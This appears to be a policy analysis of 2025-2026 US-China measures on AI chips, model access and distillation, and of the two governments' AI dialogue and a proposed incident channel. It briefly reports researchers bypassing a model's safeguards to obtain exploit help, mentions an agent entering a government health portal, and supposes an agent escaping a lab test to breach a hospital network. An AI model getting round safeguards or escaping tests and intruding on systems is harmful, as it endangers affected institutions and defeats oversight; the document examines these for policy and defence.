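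None of these rules limits how many chips an American company may buy at home. The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The exemption has a fair security reason, because Washington can supervise American companies more easily. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those five countries.

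### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, telling Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the administration agreed to let sales resume, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of a trade deal that also covered Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. Neither the magnets nor the revenue share reduces the danger of a Chinese supercomputer, which was the administration's stated reason for requiring the licence.

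In December 2025 Trump went further and approved the H200, this time in return for a 25 per cent cut. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. BIS had presumed it would refuse such sales, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening, which addresses a security danger. Two other conditions mainly give American companies priority, since exports could not reduce the supply for American customers and shipments to China could not exceed half of those to the United States.

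American law forbids the government from charging a fee for an export licence. This may be why the payment became a tariff, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Nvidia chips are made abroad, enter the United States for testing, incur the tariff and then go on to China.

Officials maintain that selling H200 chips to China serves security. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) repeats Trump's stated purpose, "to strengthen national security". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the likely reasoning is that Chinese companies that can buy H200s will put less effort into replacing them, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell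 chips stay out of their reach. This reasoning is coherent, but it equates security with keeping the US lead in technology.

Officials probably allowed the sales mainly because they thought the risk was small, or worth taking to keep China dependent, rather than for the money. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Even if the tariff applied to the full price, it would have raised about $600 million, too little to sway a government that really feared what the chips would do. If the risk was small, the earlier ban was stricter than security required.

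### Who may use Mythos and Fable

In September 2025, Anthropic banned customers that are more than half Chinese-owned. Its announcement gave both security and competition as reasons. Anthropic argued that Beijing can legally compel such companies to share data and cooperate with its intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Anthropic's models to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied firms.

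American firms face no such ownership test, though Anthropic kept Mythos from most of them too. It also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then labelled it a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic invokes safety only to hurt competitors. Nobody has reported that it offered China access in exchange for anything.

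Beijing is unconvinced, and its Commerce Ministry complains that some American AI companies abuse their competitive advantage by putting "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms" into their user agreements, as translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*.

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He relied partly on a rule about technology that could help the military intelligence services of countries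 such as China and Russia. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown call it unprecedented to use such grounds against every foreigner in the world.

It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and write a demonstration attack for one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and several older American models could do the same when Anthropic tested them. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

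A better argument for the order is that Anthropic's own ban on Chinese companies was failing to keep some of them out. In September, American agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained its models on Fable's answers, presumably through accounts that did not look Chinese. A ban on all foreigners would have made this harder. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, though Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the report came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

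The order made little sense as protection for American business, because it took an American product off the market and left Kimi on sale. The August framework for reviewing new models has the same bias, because it leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A Chinese developer that publishes its weights therefore does not need permission, whereas Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that American developers now do in practice, if not in law.

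The government eased the order on 26 June by letting more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, and lifted it four days later. In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, and computing power to test them. These concessions addressed the danger, but Lutnick still said the outcome would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, objected that the bureau that had stopped the models was letting advanced chips go to China "in exchange for a cut of the take". A share of revenue does not make those exports any less dangerous.

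The administration may also have wanted to discipline Anthropic for being uncooperative, a motive that is neither security nor competition. The two had been quarrelling for months, and Amodei had reportedly resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Nobody has shown that officials had this motive, but a rule that sorted every measure into threats and competition would not cover it.

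### The distillation charges

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory on 8 September 2026 accusing six Chinese firms of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models, and that Chinese companies avoided detection by spreading their questions across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers.

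American officials have cited both security dangers and commercial injuries. In April Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that in September the agencies warned about China's military and cyberattack capabilities. But Kratsios also objected that the copies sell for less, and the agencies noted that Chinese developers saved money by sharing premium subscriptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Sharing subscriptions may cheat Anthropic, but it does not threaten US security.

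The argument that distillation strips out safeguards is weaker than it sounds. A company can leave out refusals whether it learns from Claude's answers or develops the same abilities by itself, and users can get round any safeguards an open-weight model does have. The danger comes from releasing the abilities, so a rule to prevent it would have to cover American open-weight models as well.

Speed is a better security argument, because distillation shortens the time before a dangerous ability of an American model appears in a Chinese one. Yet officials have belittled the method. Kratsios wrote that companies relying on it should have little confidence in their own models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On the day of the advisory, Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If China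 stayed permanently seven months behind, it could still do a lot of damage with a hacking model, but it would not win the race, which is the outcome Washington says it fears most.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that companies use everywhere. It accused the United States of tying "the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". It also said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively and that Washington does not call this an attack.

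The comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers publish their models and mostly let others build on them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing products. An American start-up that secretly distilled Claude would break the same terms as Moonshot, but the response would probably come from Anthropic's lawyers rather than the National Security Agency. The agencies admit that distillation is common and object to its scale and malicious intent.

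Nobody has yet traded the distillation charges for anything, perhaps because the advisory imposes no penalty that Washington could offer to lift. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also repeated that China was willing to hold AI talks.

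### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese notice about Claude Code warns specifically that users' data could go abroad without their consent. China's industry ministry regularly names Chinese apps that collect data without consent, so the complaint about consent would apply to a domestic firm as well. The complaint about data going abroad applies mainly to foreign firms, because a Chinese tool would have less reason to send data to America. There is no sign that Beijing has offered to withdraw the notice in exchange for anything. But the notice does have commercial consequences. Alibaba, which banned Claude internally after the warning about a backdoor, sells its own coding tool.

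Beijing also restricts Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The suspicion had some basis, because American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location. China has since barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, and its planning agency must approve every purchase of H200s. The chips have to pass through the United States so that Washington can collect a tariff, which has reportedly made the Chinese government more worried about hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

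The approvals look more like industrial policy. In the summer of 2026 ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, because Beijing wanted its leading developers to keep training competitive models. Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their other H200s outside the mainland, to support Chinese chipmakers. If the H200 has a backdoor, 10,000 of them in ByteDance's data centres would already be a serious problem. The ban in state-funded data centres is easier to explain as security, since those centres presumably hold more that a spy would want.

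Minerals are the clearest case of security restrictions being traded in negotiations. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing cited national security and banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in radars, night-vision equipment and ammunition. A year later it suspended the ban as part of a trade truce, although the minerals' military uses had not changed. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV. Washington did much the same under the truce, suspending a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

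### The answers side by side

| Measure | Danger named | Would it bind a domestic firm? | Traded for a commercial concession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls since 2022 | Chinese weapons, faster military planning, human rights abuses | No; American firms may buy the chips | In part, through the H20 and H200 sales and the 2025 truce |
| Licensed H20 and H200 sales | Use in a Chinese supercomputer or by the military | No; American buyers have priority | Yes, for 15 and then 25 per cent, and in a deal that covered magnets |
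| Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese companies and institutions | Beijing could compel them to help its intelligence services | No ownership test for Americans, but most also lacked Mythos | No known trade; it cost Anthropic sales |
| US order of 12 June 2026 | None in the letter; later, a way past Fable's safeguards | Yes; it shut down an American product | No; Anthropic gave safeguards and access for testing |
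| US distillation advisory | Missing safeguards, Chinese military and hacking capabilities | The same terms of use, but probably not the same agencies | Not so far |
| Chinese notice about Claude Code | User data sent abroad without consent | In part | No known trade |
| Chinese limits on Nvidia chips | Backdoors | No; they favour Chinese chipmakers | No known trade, but Beijing eased them when its developers needed chips |
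| Chinese ban on mineral exports | Unspecified threat to national security | No; it applied to exports to the United States | Yes, in the 2025 truce |

Almost every measure responds to a plausible danger and also helps some country's industry. If negotiators had to classify each measure as either security or competition, each government would classify its own as security and the other's as competition, and both could cite real evidence.

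The two governments might do better to separate the parts of each measure that serve security from those that serve competition. Screening the buyers of H200s addresses a security danger, but reserving supply for American customers does not. Security talks should cover complaints about safeguards and leave complaints about shared subscriptions to a commercial court. Beijing could keep foreign chips out of government data centres and let ByteDance buy as many as it likes. This approach would not settle whether the lead in AI is itself a security matter, and people who think it is would still want to keep the newest chips from China. But it would remove some restrictions that even they would find hard to defend.

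### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Chip controls serve neither security nor competition unless they work, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told investors that the share had fallen to zero. Chinese chipmakers have not filled the gap. According to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but got 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last about three years. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's. Many Chinese developers run their models on domestic chips,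 but most still train them on American ones.

Huang argued for years that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Huawei's output has grown quickly. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Liang put its capacity for 2026 at about 750,000. If both figures are right, capacity has nearly quadrupled. However, Kessler was defending the controls, and Liang's remarks may not be genuine. Huawei might also have expanded without the controls, since Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022.

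Chinese models have kept up better than Chinese chips. Goel describes Moonshot's K3 as almost level with the most advanced American models, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. If the controls had steadily deprived Chinese laboratories of the chips they needed, that lag would probably have grown. Supporters of the controls can answer that China would have caught up by now without them, though nobody can test that claim directly.

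Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies could still rent American computing power abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on foreign data centres could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, come to less than $10 billion a year. The forecast may include some customers who are not Chinese, but it suggests that Chinese companies were getting far more American computing power by renting it abroad than by importing chips. If the new rule closes that route, 2027 will be a much better test of the controls than any year so far.

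Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending permission to enter the mainland. That is four-fifths of the number of chips Liang expected Huawei to make in the whole year. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused delivery of the H200 even before Nvidia stopped shipping it that month. The compute gap therefore reflects Chinese policy as well as American policy.

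### What would separate the motives

Officials' statements are weak evidence of their motives, because they may not know those motives themselves and will rarely admit to commercial ones. Their behaviour over time is better evidence. Suppose Washington restricts a chip because 10,000 of them can train a model that helps to design a virus. If the aim is security, the limit should become stricter as developers learn to train such a model with fewer chips. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead would instead relax the limit whenever a faster chip came out.

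Trump described the second policy in a November interview. According to HeadTopics, he said Washington might let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them. The delay is strong evidence of a wish to lead, but security could explain part of it. By then, American companies may have used better models to repair their software, leaving fewer flaws for a Chinese model trained on Blackwell chips to find and attack. This argument works for hacking but is much weaker for biological viruses, because protecting people from a virus is harder than repairing software.

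Motive can also be judged by whether a government lifts a restriction once the danger it named is removed. Washington lifted the June order after Anthropic blocked the reported technique, which counts in favour of a security motive. China's industry ministry could do the same for Claude Code by specifying which behaviour Anthropic must change and clearing the tool once independent engineers confirm the change. If the ministry kept its warning after that, it would look like it was trying to help Chinese coding tools.

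Licensing records could show which buyers BIS refuses. If it refused Chinese hospitals as often as companies that supply the army, military danger would explain very little about its decisions, unless BIS had evidence that the hospitals were passing on their chips. The bureau could publish its reasons by type of buyer without naming anyone. Congress could also ask for the memos officials wrote before each decision, to see whether the officials discussed weapons or market share.

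The claim about backdoors in Nvidia's chips should be the easiest to test. China has had H20s for years, and its engineers can take one apart. If they found a backdoor, Beijing would gain a great deal by publishing the finding, because every other country that buys Nvidia's chips would want to know.

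## Whether separate arrangements last: the 2015 cyber pledge and the AI talks of 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have agreed once before on a line between security and competition, in a pledge that distinguished hacking by its motive. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets online, or knowingly support such theft, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so a Chinese spy could still break into the Pentagon's computers, and an American spy into the Chinese army's, without violating it.

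In 2015 the two governments tolerated cyber operations carried out for national security and banned those meant to benefit companies. Yuyuantantian's 2026 post proposes almost the reverse for AI, restricting security threats and leaving companies free to compete. But both arrangements need a test for deciding whether a particular case is allowed, and both governments must keep accepting the results.

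### The 2015 pledge

Obama got the pledge partly by threatening sanctions. In the weeks before the summit, his officials signaled that they were preparing to sanction Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets, and Beijing sent its head of domestic security, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to work out a deal. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help investigating hackers, to hold ministerial meetings twice a year, and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

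A line based on motive is hard to apply. A jet engine design is useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, so if a hacker working for the Chinese state copied one, Beijing could call it military espionage, and nothing in the file would prove otherwise. The line also permitted some of the most harmful hacking. Earlier in 2015, the American government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. The pledge would have allowed this because it was ordinary espionage.

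In its June 2016 report *Red Line Drawn*, the American security company FireEye counted the networks broken into by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. After the pledge, FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its competitor CrowdStrike reported an intrusion the day after the pledge was announced.

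The fall in detected intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it. FireEye's analysts also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against corruption (which made it riskier for officers to hack companies on the side), and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The hackers may also have got better at avoiding detection. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and a few skilled spies leave fewer traces than many clumsy ones. The pledge probably helped to keep the number low, but all these changes happened within two years, so it is impossible to separate their effects using the count alone.

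American officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. The US Trade Representative reported in March 2018 that the thefts had continued. That November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men with working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 American technology companies. Beijing denied the accusation. The thefts described in the Trade Representative's report came before the first tariffs based on it, which followed four months after its release. The trade war therefore can't explain those thefts, even though a government already paying tariffs has less to lose by stealing.

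A year or two of less commercial hacking is a decent result for a pledge that had no inspectors, but the two governments had no agreed way to decide whether one of them had broken it. A limit on what an AI model can do would be easier to check than a rule about intent, at least for models that outsiders can test. The 2015 wording would also be little help with today's complaints, because it binds governments and the American distillation charges are mainly against companies. It would not prohibit Chinese intelligence from stealing the trained parameters of Anthropic's Mythos, as long as the purpose was national security.

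### Talks that Beijing has suspended

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control for the first time in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 Beijing suspended plans for another round of talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The State Department complained that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

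Beijing had done much the same in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It suspended talks on subjects unrelated to the visit: climate change, illegal drugs, and how the two militaries can avoid accidents at sea and in the air. The regular military meetings resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

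The arms control talks were already separate from trade, but Beijing suspended them anyway. Separation may even have made them easier to suspend, since Beijing seems to have picked talks that Washington wanted and that China could stop without losing money. Economic talks continued, and American and Chinese finance officials met in Shanghai in August 2024, less than a month after the suspension.

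### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then in Biden's White House and now at Anthropic, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. Each government published its own account, and there was no second meeting before Biden left office.

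The Geneva talks stalled mainly because the two delegations had come to discuss different things. The delegates were also too junior to save the talks. A department head at the Foreign Ministry cannot tell China's industry ministry what to disclose, and nobody in Chhabra's position could have changed the chip controls. With an American election six months away, Beijing also had little reason to hurry.

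The statement on nuclear weapons did better. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in nearly the same words in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement needs no further meetings to stay in force, and neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway. However, it gives neither government a way to check whether the other is complying.

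### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the agenda. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry told reporters that the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to an essay from Fudan University, the summit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine.

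The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) promised a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American version of the doctrine read "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which is also the Chinese formula. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained that fairness means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a China Watch supplement. Taken literally, this definition would rule out the American aim of staying as far ahead in AI as possible. Trump's officials evidently do not read it that way, but Beijing can now quote a text that both governments have published.

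The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks and mentions the AI discussion only in its last sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later He Yadong, the spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", then in its eighth round. He said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. The Chinese text of the briefing, which Wallstreetcn carried, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the two leads.

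Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement in Washington later that week. The American fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists AI in its section on making the world safer, well away from the tariff arrangements. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas. In both versions, the governments will exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents.

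The two governments' accounts differ slightly. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text does not mention this and still uses "artificial intelligence". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Foreign Ministry "in November 2026". Neither text states what the dialogue is supposed to produce. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, tried to set a limit by writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Xi had called for a global framework in July, so the two governments may already disagree about where the talks should lead.

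### What Beijing wanted to discuss in November

Soon after the New York session Yuyuan Tantian published a suggested agenda, and it was much more practical than the August attack on Anthropic. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the writers that time was too short in September and that specific questions would wait until November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI Dialogue Will Discuss in November") lists three:

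- **Grading risks.** Which situations count as a major risk, and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control?
- **Reporting incidents.** Which incidents must each country report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not?
- **A wider framework.** How can China take a full part in the discussion, and how can other countries be heard?

The writers still want the definitions to come first, because they think joint action is impossible while the two countries mean different things by "major risk". But they no longer insist that Washington audit its own companies before serious talks begin. They also found a possible way around a slow federal government. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told them that his state could try cooperation first and build trust from there. California could share its experience of regulating AI companies, but it could not promise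 Beijing anything about American export controls or intelligence agencies.

Bessent's own agenda, which he set out in a speech in New York on 10 November, also covered incidents but left out definitions. According to The Straits Times, he wanted to exchange testing methods, "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and keep people in command of the technology. In the same speech he discussed tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

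### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

The week of the Shenzhen summit began with friction over technology. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting American chips abroad. The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries would affect the meeting. According to China News Service, she objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said the two sides were still in touch about the summit.

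Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The sentence does not mention weapons or armies. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reports that the White House had not published its own account by the end of that day.

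In a television interview the next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on a limit for military AI. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement about the talks, so the limit is known only from Bessent, who described it in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions".

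These are very different rules. A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so navies have long used systems that can fire without waiting for a person. The first rule would forbid that, while the second might allow it, depending on what "major" means. The second might also allow an AI system to choose hundreds of small targets, none of them major by itself.

| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
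|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nearly the same |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026", channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026", channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing in writing on military AI; Bessent says AI must not act alone in "major military actions" | AI should always remain "under human control"; nothing on military use |

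An unwritten understanding can still be useful. Xi may have been willing to say something in private that the Chinese army would not want to see in writing. But an officer who designs a weapon needs to know the rule, and so does anyone who wants to accuse the other side of breaking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

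Bessent also separated a security issue from competition with China, which American officials rarely do. Asked how Washington could agree to limits with China while trying to win the race, he said the question had "two very different" parts, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). One was the race, in which America had to stay ahead. The other was human control of military operations, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He separated only this one issue, however. In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He therefore treated hacking, which both governments fear, as part of the race.

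Trump was vaguer. He announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he had repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are compatible, since a rule agreed by two countries is perhaps not globalist, but they give a negotiator very little idea of which limits he would accept.

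### Whether the November round took place

Officials were supposed to resume the dialogue on 27 November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported beforehand that both governments had confirmed the date and that their teams were working within the trade mechanism to settle the agenda and participants. There is no confirmation so far that officials met that day, and no known result.

A delay would not necessarily mean that the talks had failed. United Daily News reports that in September the two sides had agreed on no date more specific than the last quarter of the year, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Either government could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since nobody has defined what an exchange is, but that would not settle any of the questions on Yuyuan Tantian's list. Sam Bresnick of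 Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for November was for each country to explain how it sees the risks. Even that would require a meeting of people who know the subject.

### How the incident channel would work

Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. If the channel is to help the hospital, something like this has to happen:

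1. The laboratory notices and tells the American government.
2. An American official decides that the incident is serious enough to pass on.
3. A designated office sends a notice to its Chinese counterpart.
4. Chinese officials warn the hospital, which disconnects the affected machines.
5. The two offices keep in touch until somebody has stopped the agent, and later exchange an explanation.

The September texts create the channel in one sentence each and settle none of these steps.

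**Domestic reporting** has to come first, because Washington cannot tell Beijing about an incident that no company has reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules do only part of this. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. China's internet regulator gives most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but that rule applies to the organisation under attack, not the model's developer. Beijing might therefore hear from a hospital under attack long before it heard from Washington. The American notice would still be valuable, because the hospital would know only that its systems had been breached.

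The two countries could set the threshold for notifying each other in several ways. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. According to Stan, the United States had proposed before the September summit that the two sides alert each other to incidents that count as national security threats.

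An OpenAI agent recently got into an Australian government portal for health data. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required a notice as soon as OpenAI found out. Chan's might never have required one if the agent did no lasting damage. American officials could have argued either way about national security. Triolo's test is the easiest to apply quickly, since an engineer can see that an agent has entered a system long before anyone has added up the harm. But it would produce many notices about trivial intrusions, and people might stop reading them.

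The two governments would also have to decide who sends and receives notifications. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that one of the real questions is "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Triolo suggests technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which already tests frontier models. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so Chinese officials might hesitate to tell it much. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

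A phone line to senior officials is not enough by itself, because they may decide not to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart because he had to think about how answering would look. Two engineers who exchange test messages every week risk much less by answering.

The two governments also have to protect secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on this. An American notice could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a Chinese reply could reveal the weak points of a hospital or a power station. The first message does not need to include either of these details or an explanation, which can come later. It could give the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent is using, signs that would help a technician recognise it, and a contact's name.

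The recipient still has to believe the notice. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also call it an accident. A warning that arrives before the hospital has noticed anything is good evidence of an accident, because an attacker would rarely want to alert the victim. The same warning sent a week later, after Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to California, would be almost no evidence of one. The need for early warning is another reason to prefer a threshold that engineers can apply at once.

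Yuyuan Tantian's last question, about what happens if a country fails to report, has no answer yet. A penalty would be hard to enforce and might discourage late reports, which are better than none. The other country would most likely stop reporting too, which would hurt both.

### Trade officials in charge

Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI dialogue inside the trade mechanism, so it is not fully separate from the trade talks. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, usually attends. But nobody has reported a deal that exchanges AI safety for tariffs or chips, so for now AI is a separate item on a shared agenda.

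The arrangement could easily end the AI talks, because the trade truce is fragile. In November China extended its suspension of a 24 per cent tariff on American goods by only two months, VOA reported. Beijing also wants Washington to carry out the agreed tariff cuts before China buys more American farm goods, according to Reuters' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). If the two governments quarrel over soybeans in January, He and Bessent may stop meeting, and the AI dialogue has no other channel.

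These officials also have to divide their attention between AI and other issues. When He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, three weeks before the planned AI round, the Chinese side protested about American trade restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI.

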